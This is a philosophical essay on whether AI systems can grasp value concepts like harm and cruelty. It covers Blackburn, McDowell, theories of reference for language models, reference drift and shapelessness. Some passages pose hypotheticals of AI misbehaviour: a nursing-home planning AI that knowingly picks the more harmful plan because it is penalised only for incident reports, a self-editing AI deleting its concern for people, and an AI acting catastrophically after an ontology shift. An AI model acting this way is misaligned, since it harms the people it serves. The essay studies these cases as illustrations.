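Blackburn (1985), in *Errors and the Phenomenology of Value*, applied the idea to remarks that sound realist. Satoshi Kodama's Japanese summary of the essay, *サイモン・ブラックバーン「錯誤と価値の現象」*, gives the example "Even if we approved of bear-baiting, it would still be wrong". On Blackburn's reading, the speaker is objecting to the bear's pain, which our approval would not relieve.

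The same reading also works for the drug that left a town untroubled by cruelty. We can condemn the beatings there because of what they do to the victims, and condemn the drug for making everyone indifferent. We don't need a rigidified definition, because our objection to the beatings isn't about anyone's responses. However, the drugged residents can express their attitudes too. Blackburn can call them mistaken, but only by relying on a sensibility they no longer share.

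Blackburn argues that people who accept this theory need not take morality less seriously. He imagines Fred and Mabel, who long to marry but give each other up because they believe that duty forbids it. An account of their upbringing could explain why they feel bound, but Blackburn denies that it would make the feeling irrational. Likewise, if Mabel laughs at Fred's whiskers, telling her that funniness is a projection doesn't make her laughter irrational. The theory would shake some people, such as those who think that nothing matters unless it belongs to a reality independent of us, but Blackburn blames a defect in their sensibility. Kodama doubts that finding a defect here is very different from finding an error, as Mackie did.

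### Where values differ from colors

Realists such as McDowell compared values to colors in order to show that a property can be real even though only creatures with a certain sensibility can detect it. Blackburn listed six ways in which the comparison fails:

1. It is a scientific discovery that colors depend on physical properties, and someone can talk about a red rose without knowing it. But someone who doesn't realize that a person's goodness depends on what the person is otherwise like hasn't understood goodness.
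2. Scientists study the faults in eyes that make people color-blind. They don't study in the same way the faults of character that make people morally blind.
3. If everyone's vision changed so that blue things looked red, there would be no more blue things. If everyone came to accept cruelty to animals, it would still be wrong.
4. Moral practice varies much more from one way of life to another, and people contest moral words in a way that they don't contest color words.
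5. We may respond to a color however we like, but moral judgments are practical, and nobody can see that an act is wrong and have no concern about it.
6. People are good as fathers or good as commanders, but nothing is red as a father.

The first two matter for checking an AI. If it calls one event harmful and another harmless, and can name no other difference between them, it hasn't grasped the concept of harm. We can run that test without a theory of harm, but we can't calibrate the AI as we would a camera, because there is no agreed instrument to compare it with.

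The fifth matters most and is the easiest to dispute. If Blackburn is right, an AI that sorts harmful events from harmless ones with perfect accuracy, but doesn't care, isn't judging anything harmful. But an exhausted nurse can apparently recognize that a patient needs help and feel nothing about it. Blackburn could answer that the nurse would normally care, while we couldn't say the same of the AI.

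Blackburn mainly objects that talk of perceiving values explains nothing. Shapes affect our senses, which explains how we detect them. We can also explain how people apply "red", because they check their judgments against those of others in good light. Blackburn thinks moral properties have no comparable effects, and the third difference shows that general agreement doesn't settle what is wrong.

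### McDowell's answer

McCauley (2007), in *Red, Riotous and Wrong*, points out that McDowell and his allies drew an analogy between values and colors and expected the two to differ. McDowell's claim that values merit our responses already accommodates the third difference, since cruelty can still merit horror when nobody feels any.

McCauley uses the same point to answer an objection from Elijah Millgram. Millgram points out that a joke stops being funny by the hundredth telling. If values were like that, the hundredth holocaust would leave us unmoved, and rightly so. McCauley replies that only the responses of people with a well-developed moral sensibility count, and that these don't fade. That may be true of an ideally virtuous person, but an AI that learned from the reactions of actual people, some of whom have grown used to terrible things, would still have to work out whose reactions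 had faded.

In his lecture, McDowell also responds to Blackburn's demand for an explanation. Blackburn offers two options. Either we have our sentiments because we perceive moral features, or moral features are products of our sentiments. McDowell suggests that the two could be related without either coming first.

If we are to explain a feature as the projection of a response, we should be able to say what the response is without mentioning the feature. Disgust passes this test, because we can recognize nausea without any idea of disgustingness. Amusement may not pass, because we can't identify it simply as an inclination to laugh, since people also laugh from embarrassment. Perhaps we can only identify amusement as the state of finding something funny. If so, we can't explain funniness as the projection of amusement, because we need the idea of funniness to say what amusement is.

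Blackburn replies that it would be unsurprising if our best words for a reaction were the ones we also apply to the world we have colored with it. McDowell agrees that those words would come most naturally to us, but he thinks the projectivist still needs some other way to identify the reaction, even a clumsy one.

McDowell accepts that truth in ethics has to be earned, but thinks we can earn it by using the moral concepts we have and testing each against others. He is willing to ask how ethics fits into the world that science describes, but objects to assuming at the outset that the scientific facts are all the facts. Blackburn finds this approach unhelpful, because someone who asks why we think human happiness is good, and is told that it is good, learns nothing about how creatures like us came to moralize.

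### Modeling an attitude and sharing it

If there is no property to track, the concept of harm can survive in an AI in two ways. The AI might model our attitude, as an anthropologist can learn which foods a community finds unclean without finding any of them unclean. Or it might share the attitude and oppose what we oppose.

On Blackburn's view, an AI makes value judgments only if it shares the attitude they express. An AI without that attitude is predicting what people would say when it reports that a prank was harmful. The reference question then loses most of its importance. On Moral Twin Earth, the visitor and the local disagree about a lie because one is against it and the other isn't, whatever property regulates their words. Likewise, an AI that opposed only bodily injury would disagree with us about humiliation, and we could argue with it. The motive question remains, because judging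 an event harmful consists largely in being against it.

An error theorist would see an advantage in the AI that only models us, because it avoids our false belief in objective demands. But that AI has no reason of its own to prevent a beating. A designer who accepted the error theory and still wanted the AI to help would need one that opposed beatings without believing that they are objectively forbidden.

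Blackburn and McDowell disagree about whether modeling from the outside is possible. According to Ross and Turner, Blackburn separates fact from value with what he calls an input-output function. Roughly, the facts of a situation go in and an attitude comes out. An AI could learn such a function from examples if it could recognize the attitude. McDowell's remarks about amusement suggest that this may be hard, since distress at harm may be no easier than amusement to identify by its outward signs. The AI might have to learn the concepts of harm and distress at harm together.

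McDowell's argument counts against building the concept out of separately defined reactions, but an AI could still acquire it through long exposure to the whole practice. Children start without either concept and acquire both, and McDowell himself describes amusement as something people have to learn to distinguish from other laughter.

### Values as fictional characters

Wentworth and Lorell give an account of a person's values that doesn't place those values in the outside world. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, they imagine a television showing a strange object called a squirgle. A one-off program generated the images, so no squirgle exists anywhere. Viewers can still recognize it from one scene to the next, predict that a shiny spot will still be there later, and discover a scratch they had missed. Anyone who refuses to think in terms of a squirgle will find the images harder to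 predict. Readers can learn new facts about Harry Potter in the same sense.

Wentworth and Lorell think our values are like this, and we see them on a screen made of the reward signals in our brains. A person's values are "a thing" to the extent that we can compactly summarize many of those signals as products of one consistent valuation. They stress that this is an empirical claim. If someone's signals had no such pattern, a skeptic would be right to say that the person had no values.

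The comparison explains how people can be wrong about what they value. A man may believe he would do almost anything for power, then find that he is squeamish about mistreating others to get it. If he would have been squeamish all along, he has learned something about his values rather than changed them. But aging and pregnancy can alter the signals themselves for years, and then it makes sense to say that the person's values changed.

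We can illustrate the difference with invented numbers. Suppose a record of 1,000 reward signals takes 3,000 bits to store one by one. One valuation takes 200 bits to describe and leaves 1 bit of surprise per signal, for a total of 1,200 bits. Two valuations, one for each half of the record, take 400 bits to describe. If they reduce the surprise to half a bit per signal, the total is 900 bits, and we should say that the person's values changed. If they reduce it only to 0.9 bits, the total is 1,300 bits, and one valuation is still the better summary.

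Wentworth and Lorell also want to distinguish real evidence about values from a faulty signal. When half a television screen turns blue, viewers conclude that the set is broken, since sets often break that way. Reward signals are likewise known to go wrong during a drug rush. But this comparison doesn't help much with a drug that never wears off. The signals in the drugged town would fit one valuation before the drug and another after it, just as a person's signals might before and after a pregnancy. Both changes have known physical causes, and compression gives no reason to call one a fault and the other a change of values.

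A commenter on the post makes a related objection. Some drug users say the drug has hijacked their rewards, while others say they love it. The commenter thinks the difference is whether they like the idea of themselves pursuing the drug. This resembles Lewis's view that we value what we desire to desire. It also suggests that we judge which signals are faulty partly by the values we were trying to discover.

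The comparison suggests that an AI can recover people's values, as a viewer works out the squirgle, if its model keeps enough information about their brains or behavior. This holds even if nothing in the world outside people is valuable in itself. But the AI could know those values without sharing them, just as a viewer can know everything about Harry Potter and not want him to win.

### Rescuing a value after an ontology shift

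Even someone who has an attitude can lose track of what it is about. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky addresses this problem in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* by imagining that our species values warmth for its own sake. We want the world to be warm, not just to feel warm ourselves, in the same way that we want our friends to be happy and not just seem happy. Then scientists prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. People picture the particles, feel no pleasure, and despair because they think warmth doesn't exist.

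Yudkowsky thinks they should conclude instead that warmth is real and consists of moving particles. It would be strange to demand that the lowest level of physics match the inborn picture of the world that our emotions respond to. His rule is that when X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we felt about X. People who can't rewire their emotions can follow the rule by imagining warmth whenever they think of fast-moving particles.

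He also separates two claims that the despairing people treat as one. It is a fact that heat is not a basic ingredient of the universe. The further claim that only a basic ingredient could be worth valuing is about what to value, and physics doesn't support it.

Yudkowsky compares three agents to see what could support the rescue. The first still has feelings about warmth but is confused about what to do with them, and it wants to resolve the tension. The second has erased those feelings and is indifferent to heat. The third feels about molecular motion as people once felt about warmth. The second and third are both coherent and neither wants to change, so coherence alone doesn't determine which of them the confused agent should become. Yudkowsky therefore appeals to the confused agent's existing intuitions, hoping it will find the third outcome more sensible than a life in which nothing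 like warmth matters.

He concedes that the appeal goes in a loop. "We should rescue our values" contains the word "should", and the idea that some things really should be done also needs rescuing. He prefers to call the loop self-consistent, since people who complete the rescue will still think it was the right thing to do.

Heat is an easy case because it corresponds closely to molecular motion. If people had also valued the heat of chili peppers, they would have to decide whether the burn of a pepper and the warmth of a fire were both still valuable. The rule doesn't settle that, just as chemistry didn't settle whether carbon-14 should count as carbon.

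Sometimes we should rescue the original feeling rather than the theory built on it. Suppose people believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and concluded that they valued caloric. When they learn that caloric doesn't exist, they should attach their original feeling about warmth to molecular motion rather than look for the most similar fluid. Yudkowsky recommends the same approach for someone who thought that goodness was whatever God commands and then stopped believing in God.

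But going back too far could lose a lot. Arbital notes that Christian belief in souls that God loved equally helped produce the case against slavery. Nobody is born believing that all sapient beings have rights, so an AI that discarded every moral theory with a factual mistake in its history might discard that belief too. Yudkowsky leaves open how much explicit theory a rescue should keep.

### Can an AI carry out the rescue?

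The argument is meant for the confused agent, which already has the feeling. An AI that never cared about warmth is like the indifferent agent, except that it never had to erase anything, and it has no tension to resolve. Yudkowsky accepts that arguments for valuing heat would move such an agent no more than arguments for valuing paperclips would move us.

An AI without the attitude is also less able to recover from a mistaken theory. People who valued caloric can return to the feeling that came before the theory. An AI told to maximize caloric would have no such feeling. It could give up the goal or look for the fluid most like caloric, but it would have to consult the people who set the goal to find out what it had been for. The diamond maximizer has this difficulty, and so would an AI that knew harm only through a definition.

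An AI could still carry out the rescue on our behalf. If it modeled our feelings about warmth and knew that heat is molecular motion, it could work out what the third agent would value. For the chili peppers, it could ask us or predict what we would decide. In each case, its training or design would have to give it a reason to act on the answer.

But suppose training had given an AI something that worked like our attitudes, with motives tied to its early representation of people. An ontology shift might then confuse it in the way Yudkowsky describes, and his appeal could influence it. If the AI could also edit itself, it might delete its concern for people during a brief spell of bad philosophy and afterward see no reason to restore it. Arbital calls it perhaps lucky that humans can't rewrite their own code, because someone who becomes convinced that nothing matters still has the old feelings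 and may recover.

### The error theorist's complaint

An error theorist can object that the example of heat assumes what it needs to prove. Molecular motion melts ice and passes from hot things to cold ones, so it does nearly everything we believed heat to do. But if calling an act wrong attributes an objective demand to the world, then nothing does what wrongness was supposed to do. Wrongness would be like caloric, the fluid once thought to be heat, which turned out not to exist. Using the word "wrong" for something else would then change the subject.

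Yudkowsky answers that people don't start out believing in irreducible demands. A hunter-gatherer who has never discussed the foundations of ethics has feelings about right and wrong but no theory of what they correspond to. If that is true, the objective demand belongs to a later theory, and we can return to the moral thinking that came before it. But error theorists deny this, since their theory begins from the claim that ordinary moral thought is committed to such demands. So the rescue does beg the question as an account of what "wrong" has always referred to.

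Mackie's argument doesn't imply that we should stop minding when people suffer. Its general form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism*, is to show that morality depends on some thesis and that the thesis is too strange to believe. An error theorist who recommended indifference would need a further premise, that only objective demands are worth heeding, and someone who already cared about suffering could reject it. Kalf (2018), in *Mackie's Conceptual Reform Moral Error Theory*, even reads Mackie as a reformer of moral concepts, which would put him close to the rescuers in practice.

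The dispute still matters for an AI that has to carry a concept through an ontology shift. If "wrong" referred to something all along, the AI can be mistaken about what that was, and more evidence might correct it. If the rescue gives the word a new meaning, several new meanings may suit our feelings equally well, and the AI can't discover which is right until people have chosen one.

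## Does an AI that learned our words inherit what they refer to?

An AI that learned from human writing got the word "harm" from people who were already using it to refer to something. Perhaps the AI's word refers to the same thing, even if its world model contains nothing like harm. People often refer to things they couldn't recognize. The philosopher Hilary Putnam described a speaker who knows that elms and beeches are trees but knows nothing that distinguishes them. If this speaker points at an elm and calls it a beech, they have said something false, so their word "beech" refers to beeches. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, explain that this is partly because of what philosophers call deference, in which ordinary speakers use "beech" for whatever tree the experts use it for.

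Saul Kripke described how a name spreads along a chain of speakers. Parents name a baby and mention the child to friends, who mention the child to others. Someone at the far end of the chain can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman without knowing anything that sets him apart from other physicists. Kripke added that anyone who learns the name must intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you have started a new chain.

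A name can refer to someone who doesn't fit the speaker's information about them. Mandelkern and Linzen give the example of Luke, a logic student whose only information about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano comes from a sentence that wrongly credits Peano with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, because the name's history determines whom it refers to. On an older view, which Kripke attributed to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a name refers to whatever fits the speaker's information, so Luke would be saying something true about Gödel.

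### Do the chains reach a language model?

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that when a language model learns from a sentence about Peano and then outputs it, "Peano" is connected to Peano by the history of people using the name to refer to him, whether or not the model has any access to that history. They are replying to the skeptical objection that the model has only ever received strings of symbols, whose arrangement can't determine what they stand for. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, the sentence wouldn't refer to Peano, because ants don't belong to a community that uses the name.

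Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and exchanges messages with the outside world on a screen. Most people would accept that Izzy can refer to the mathematician Peano, so isolation from the world can't be what prevents a model from doing so. But a model might need at least an implicit intention to use words as the community does, and they leave open whether models can have such an intention.

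Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), argues that language models don't need the intention Kripke requires of speakers, which is to use a name for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Koch assumes that the models have no mental states at all. Kripke's condition is meant to exclude people who depart from established use, such as someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. Because people are free to depart from established use, they need some way to commit themselves to it, and an intention does this. Even people need the intention only when they first learn a name. After that, it is enough that they don't decide to use the name differently. A model can't decide to do that, and its developers built it to continue the patterns of use in its training text. Koch concludes that this design ties the model to established use, as an intention does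 for people.

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025), Mitchell Green calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial. Models represent words as lists of numbers based on how the words are distributed in text, which doesn't seem to be how people learn them, and a model that has read about a red beach ball can't see one. Koch answers in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that the argument concerns what developers build models to do, whatever the mechanism. On Kripke's account, speakers don't have to recognize the things they name, and someone unable to apologize or give warnings could still use names. Wheeler takes a middle position in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* (2025), denying that a model's names belong to human chains but accepting that its outputs can still be true or false.

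Koch extends the argument to words for kinds of things, but it is weaker for "harm" than for "Napoleon". The argument relies on the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model on human feedback, partly to make it harmless. They might, for example, reward it for calling any request that breaks a company policy "harmful". This makes "harm" one of the words whose use they are most likely to change, and Koch concedes that an AI could be trained to deviate from human use. It is also harder to defer to experts about "harm". A speaker who is unsure about elms can rely on botanists, but people don't agree on who the experts on harm are, or whether there are any.

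### Could the outputs mean nothing?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have no meaning without a speaker's intentions. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and assumes she meant that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye still expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention determined what she said, even though her listeners' interpretation was more natural and would have made it true.

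Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has no such intention. It first splits text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and encodes "bat" the same way whichever kind of bat the writer meant. Training then teaches the model which tokens are likely to follow which. If the model has anything like beliefs, they say, those beliefs are about tokens.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond to externalism, the view that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. They accept that Luke can refer to Peano without knowing anything true about him, but they think that picking up a word from a community isn't enough, and they point out that Kripke required an intention to defer. The intention needn't be conscious or easy to put into words. On their account, someone who reads about Peano acquires a new concept, which explains how that person uses the name afterward.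 If that person later gave the name to an aardvark, a different concept would explain that use. They hold that models have no such concepts and so can't borrow a name.

They also consider a comparison with a photocopier, which has no intentions but makes meaningful copies of books. They reply that a photocopier preserves meaning only because it hardly alters the text, whereas a model isn't even sensitive to the meaning of its training text. If the people who wrote that text had used the same strings with wildly different meanings, training would probably have produced exactly the same model.

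An externalist can accept this last point. Putnam argued that if the liquid called "water" on another planet were chemically different from ours, the word would refer to a different liquid there, even if nobody on either planet knew any chemistry. Two identical models could likewise refer to different things if they had learned from different communities.

The point about "bat" is also weaker than it looks, because although the token starts with the same encoding in every sentence, the model then adjusts its internal representation to fit the surrounding words. Rhee (2026) notes in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that models can distinguish Paris, France, from Paris, Texas. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the adjusted representation still isn't about anything, but that would shift the dispute to what makes any internal state about something, which ambiguous words don't settle.

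If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, an AI's report that nobody was harmed is neither true nor false. We read a meaning into it by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. They call this ersatz meaning and accept that we can gain knowledge from it. The report could also mislead its readers, although it would be odd to call it a lie. The instruction "avoid harm" would still have its meaning, because the people who give it have intentions.

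### Do theories made for people suit machines?

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) questions whether theories of reference built for humans apply to machines. Kripke was describing people, so his account naturally mentions intentions, but reference in general might not require them. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Cappelen and Dever propose that a system can refer to an object if that object is the dominant causal source of a set of information the system received in training. Mandelkern and Linzen see less need for a new theory because they think the standard accounts already apply reasonably well. Whether theories built for humans apply to machines is also a question for other human concepts. Freire, Nahon and colleagues, in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), call for theories based on how AI systems are organized and what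 they have demonstrably done.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a word may have no dominant source, or may have the wrong one. Suppose a model has a single representation for the name "Muhammad", and its main source is a famous boxer. Cappelen and Dever's principle then implies that the model refers to the boxer even when it is telling some other Muhammad his credit score. "Harm" could have the same problem. If most of the training text containing it came from injury lawsuits, the dominant source might be injuries that people sue over. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that an effect doesn't usually represent its cause. A dent in a car door, for example, doesn't refer to whatever made it.

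Rhee thinks the debate oversimplifies reference by treating it as a link between one word and one thing. We never observe such links in other people. We judge that someone is referring to Paris because they can tell it apart from other places, answer questions about it, accept corrections and keep track of it as the conversation moves on. Rhee calls the organized set of descriptions, memories, inferences and practices behind these abilities a referential profile. A model has no memories of Paris, but Rhee argues that it may have a limited profile derived from ours, because human dealings with the world leave patterns in language and training turns those patterns into stable numerical relations.

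A profile could explain why a model applies the word "harm" to a beating but not to a vaccination. Causal accounts can't explain this, because the word has the same history in both cases. Profiles can also be more or less complete, which suggests that reference might come in degrees. If so, an AI that used "harm" correctly for injuries, but couldn't explain why humiliation is harmful or accept correction about it, would refer to harm only partially.

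But Luke is a problem for the idea of degrees. His profile of Peano is almost empty, yet he refers to Peano, not Gödel. Perhaps the chain determines what a word refers to, and the profile determines how well someone can use it. Rhee wants to extend the causal account, not replace it, so could probably accept that division.

### The word an AI uses and the concept that steers it

Suppose a gardener can't tell elms from beeches. When told to cut down the beeches, the gardener repeats the order correctly, and the word "beeches" in it refers to beeches, but the gardener then cuts down an elm.

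An AI that has learned the word "harm" could still be mistaken about what it refers to. Its choices depend on its internal concept of harm, or on whatever its world model has instead, and either may have little connection with the word.

Imagine an AI that plans staffing for a nursing home and also answers questions. It learned to talk from human text and to plan by trial and error, with a penalty whenever the staff filed an incident report. Two of its plans would lead to equally few reports, but the cheaper one would leave confused residents calling for help all night. When asked which plan is more harmful, the AI correctly names the cheaper one. It then adopts that plan anyway, because it is penalized only for reports and the cheaper plan saves money without adding any.

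On Koch's account, the AI's word "harm" refers to harm. The internal quantity can't get its reference this way, because nobody used it before the AI did, so it has no chain of earlier uses to join. Rhee describes a proposal by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that could apply here. On their view, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and was selected for doing so. Training selected this quantity because it predicted incident reports, so by their standard it is probably about incident reports, and would be even if the developers had named the variable "harm".

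The AI's word and the concept that guides its planning could also match at first and diverge later. Suppose the AI's planning did depend on a concept of harm to persons, and then an ontology shift replaced persons with something else. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on how future AIs might represent the world, describes an AI that stops believing there are any human beings and therefore does something strange and possibly catastrophic. If externalists are right, its word "person" could still refer to us, because reference doesn't depend on having true beliefs. If the AI then said there are no persons, it would be saying something false about us.

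According to the essay, such a shift is less likely for everyday concepts than for theoretical ones. An AI that can reliably pick out dogs may have no better way to do it than by the features people use. This is somewhat reassuring about the concept of a person, but less so about harm, which we can't recognize by appearance alone.

Reference is so easy to inherit that we can infer little from it about what an AI will do. Luke needed only one false sentence to refer to Peano, and an AI that refers to harm might understand it just as poorly. The gardener could have avoided the mistake by asking a botanist before cutting anything down. An AI could likewise ask people before it acts, but it would need a motive to ask, and learning our words doesn't give it one.

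### How reference can drift

Even the public word's reference might change over time. Gareth Evans raised this problem for Kripke in 1973 with the name "Madagascar". Michaelson (2022) gives a simplified version in *The Vagaries of Reference*. Sailors use the name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo learns it from them and intends to use it as they do, but mistakenly believes the place is an island. His book spreads this belief, and mapmakers draw a large island off the east coast of Africa and label it "Madagascar". Around 1500, a storm carries the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias to a large island roughly where the maps show one, and he calls it by that name.

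Everyone who passed on the name "Madagascar" meant to preserve its reference, yet it now refers to the island. The history is more complicated, since Dias's crew first called the island Saint Lawrence. *Madagascar revisited* (2014) places the decisive shift in reference in the sixteenth century.

Evans concluded that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information people associate with it. When that source changes, the reference can change too. Michaelson keeps Kripke's causal chains but argues that people can start a new one without meaning to. Someone who misapplies a name introduces a new name if the misuse is the first significant step toward a practice in which people routinely use it to coordinate their thoughts and actions on the new thing. If nothing comes of the misuse, it is only a mistake. Whether a misuse introduces a new name can therefore depend on what happens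 later, just as Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on one recording count as the first scat singing partly because of the music that followed.

If AIs learn more and more from text that other AIs wrote, small errors in how they use words can accumulate. This can happen even though Koch's mechanism would still operate at every step, with each model continuing the use it found in its training text. Marco Polo also tried to continue the use he found. Suppose people call humiliations harmful 80 percent of the time, and each model does so nine-tenths as often as the text it learned from. The first model, which learned from people, does so 72 percent of the time. If every later model learns only from the one before it, the tenth does so 28 percent of the time. If half of each later model's training text still comes from people, the decline levels off at about 65 percent. These numbers are invented,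 but they illustrate how much difference a steady supply of human text could make.

The tenth model uses "harm" differently from us, but it might still be referring to harm and making many mistakes about it. The reference would drift only if the AIs attached the word to something else, as Dias did with "Madagascar". Suppose one of them builds a detector for bodily injury and labels the readings "harm", because AI-written text has led it to expect that harm is injury. Other AIs then use the readings to make plans and assign blame. By Michaelson's test, this could establish a new practice in which "harm" refers to injury. By Evans's test, the reference might change earlier, once injuries had become the main source of the information the AIs associate with the word.

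One way to distinguish drift from error is to correct the AIs and see how they respond. If we tell them that people count humiliation as harm, and they change their plans as well as their answers, they had probably misunderstood our concept. If they acknowledge that humans use the word that way but keep making plans that treat only injury as harm, they probably mean something different by the word, and we and they are like the two populations on Moral Twin Earth.

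If Michaelson is right, we won't always be able to tell at the time whether an AI is misusing a word or changing what it refers to, because that may depend on whether the new use lasts. Early corrections would therefore be especially valuable, since a misuse that nobody builds on remains a mistake. But we can correct AIs only while our own use stays the same, and people read what AIs write. If we learned from them to use "harm" in a narrower sense that excludes humiliation, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

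## Can a mind that lacks a human response learn where the concept applies?

Correcting an AI one case at a time works only if the AI can extend the corrections to cases nobody has mentioned. Suppose an AI has nothing like pity or horror, and people teach it the word "cruel" by labeling thousands of acts. It can learn to apply the word to new acts if the cruel ones share a feature it can detect, but it may be unable to if all they share is that people recoil from them.

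Cruelty is a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts concepts like kind, tactful and cruel with thin ones like right and bad. We might expect an outsider to find thick concepts easier to learn, since calling an act cruel at least conveys something about what happened.

### The shapelessness argument

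John McDowell gave a reason for doubt in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981). Philosophers generally accept that two acts can't differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some other way, such as how much pain they cause, and they call this supervenience. McDowell pointed out that supervenience doesn't guarantee that cruel acts share a pattern. However many we list, if we describe them without evaluating them, there may be no way of "grouping just such items together" (quoted in Väyrynen, *Shapelessness in Context*). His point applies to any evaluative word, and Simon Blackburn named it shapelessness.

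Most people would call it cruel for a guard to falsely tell a condemned prisoner that a pardon is coming, for a child to pull the wings off a fly, or for a teacher to read a pupil's diary aloud to the class. A nurse who tells a dying patient that he looks well also raises a false hope, and a surgeon does more bodily damage than the child, but neither is cruel. Someone who feels for the victims can easily sort these cases. An outsider who knew only which words people spoke and which tissues they damaged might find no rule that fits all the cases, and so be unable to judge a new one.

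Color categories can have a pattern that an outsider can find. Suppose an AI with a spectrometer learns that surfaces A and B from the four-band example look the same to us under even light. If it also knows that our toy eye has three receptors, it can find every other match by adding multiples of the difference between A and B to B. It can predict that a surface it has never measured, reflecting (0.5, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1), will also match B, and that no surface outside this series will. It has then learned the whole category from one pair, without seeing any color. McDowell suggests that cruelty may have no such pattern for an outsider to find.

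Väyrynen distinguishes two versions of the claim that concepts like "cruel" are shapeless. On the weaker version, the meaning of "cruel" doesn't include a nonevaluative pattern that determines where the word applies. On the stronger version, no such pattern exists, so even long moral inquiry couldn't find one. Only the stronger version would stop an AI from learning where the concept applies, because the AI doesn't need the pattern to be part of the word's meaning. Väyrynen also notes that a concept isn't shapeless just because its pattern is too complex for people to think or put into words. An AI might be able to learn a pattern like that.

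According to Väyrynen, nobody has given a direct argument for the stronger version. McDowell claims only to remove a "prejudice" against it. The boldest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone defend is that evaluative concepts are shapeless for all we know, and Väyrynen replies that they also might not be.

Shapelessness is also not special to values. Väyrynen suggests that pain and belief may have no pattern that we could describe without psychological terms, because many different physical states could play the role of pain. Whether a concept looks shapeless therefore depends on the terms available to the learner. An AI that could describe acts only in terms of particles would have no realistic chance of learning where a value concept applies, but the task would be much easier for one whose world model already included pain, hope and humiliation.

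In *Shapelessness and the Thick*, Roberts (2011) argues that McDowell's remarks are about evaluation in general, so they should apply to "wrong" as much as to "cruel". Roberts also describes a way of dividing thick concepts into two parts. In the simplest version, an act is tactful if and only if it has some nonevaluative property T and is good because it has T. If this worked for "cruel", an AI could learn the descriptive part and apply the word perfectly without minding cruelty. Roberts argues that McDowell's remarks don't rule out all such analyses, though many philosophers think they do. According to Roberts, anyone who insists that thick concepts can't be divided has to accept that evaluative concepts are shapeless.

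### Learning from a finite list

People also begin without the concept. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith build on this in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000, reprinted 2024). We learn words from a finite number of examples and then apply them to things we have never met. Nobody has seen every game, but after enough examples most people can tell whether something new is one. According to Tsu's *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2012), Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that the examples must have something in common that learners pick up, though it may be enormously complex. It may also be a list of alternatives, so that every game has at least one of several features but no single feature belongs to them all.

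Jackson, Pettit and Smith also point out that our moral judgments closely follow the descriptions we are given. We hear that someone broke a promise and think the act was wrong. We change our minds when we learn that breaking it saved a life, and change them back when we learn that many more people died as a result. If the acts we call wrong shared no descriptive pattern, they argue, it would be incredible that we apply the word so consistently.

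How many examples a learner needs depends on how simple the pattern is. Suppose we describe every act by 20 yes-or-no features, which allows for 1,048,576 different acts. If cruelty had no pattern at all, labels for 10,000 of these acts would reveal nothing about the rest. But suppose it depended on just three of the features, and the learner didn't know which three. There are 1,140 ways to choose three features and 256 possible rules for each choice, so the learner has at most 291,840 rules to consider. By a standard result in learning theory, a learner who adopts any rule that fits all the examples needs no more than

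*m* = (ln *H* + ln(1/δ)) / ε

random examples to have a probability of at least 1 − δ of ending up with an error rate of ε or less. Here *H* is the number of possible rules. For an error rate of 5 percent and a probability of 95 percent, *m* is 312.

This result assumes that new cases come from the same source as the examples. It doesn't guarantee that someone who learned "cruel" only from schoolyard examples would apply it correctly in a prison.

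Tsu gives several replies in defense of shapelessness. One, from Garfield, is that if the common feature were simple enough for people to learn, somebody should have been able to state it, and nobody has, even for games. If it is enormously complex, Jackson, Pettit and Smith must explain how people learn it. Another reply is that people may not need a common feature to learn a concept. In experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, people took longer to identify penguins than robins as birds, which suggests that they compare new cases with typical ones. They may also learn rules of thumb with exceptions, such as that birds fly but penguins don't. Jonathan Dancy similarly argued, in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), that we can learn moral concepts from instances without relying on the kind of similarities that would support general principles.

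These replies weaken the case for a hidden common feature, but they don't support the claim that an outsider couldn't learn the word "cruel", because a machine can also learn typical cases and exceptions. Image-recognition software identifies birds without being given a definition of a bird.

Tsu's final reply, which is closer to McDowell's own view, is that the acts may be united by how we respond to them. McDowell takes from the philosopher Stanley Cavell the idea that people agree in their use of words because they share interests, feelings, a sense of humor and a sense of what is outrageous. Tsu gives the example of a grown man who dresses in colorful costumes and dances for his aged parents. To a Chinese observer, this is an act of filial piety. A foreigner could watch the dance several times, notice what the performances had in common, and still have no idea why the dance counts as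 filial piety. *Patterns, Particularism and Seeing the Similarity* (2002) goes further and argues that speakers' judgments of similarity help to make the pattern what it is.

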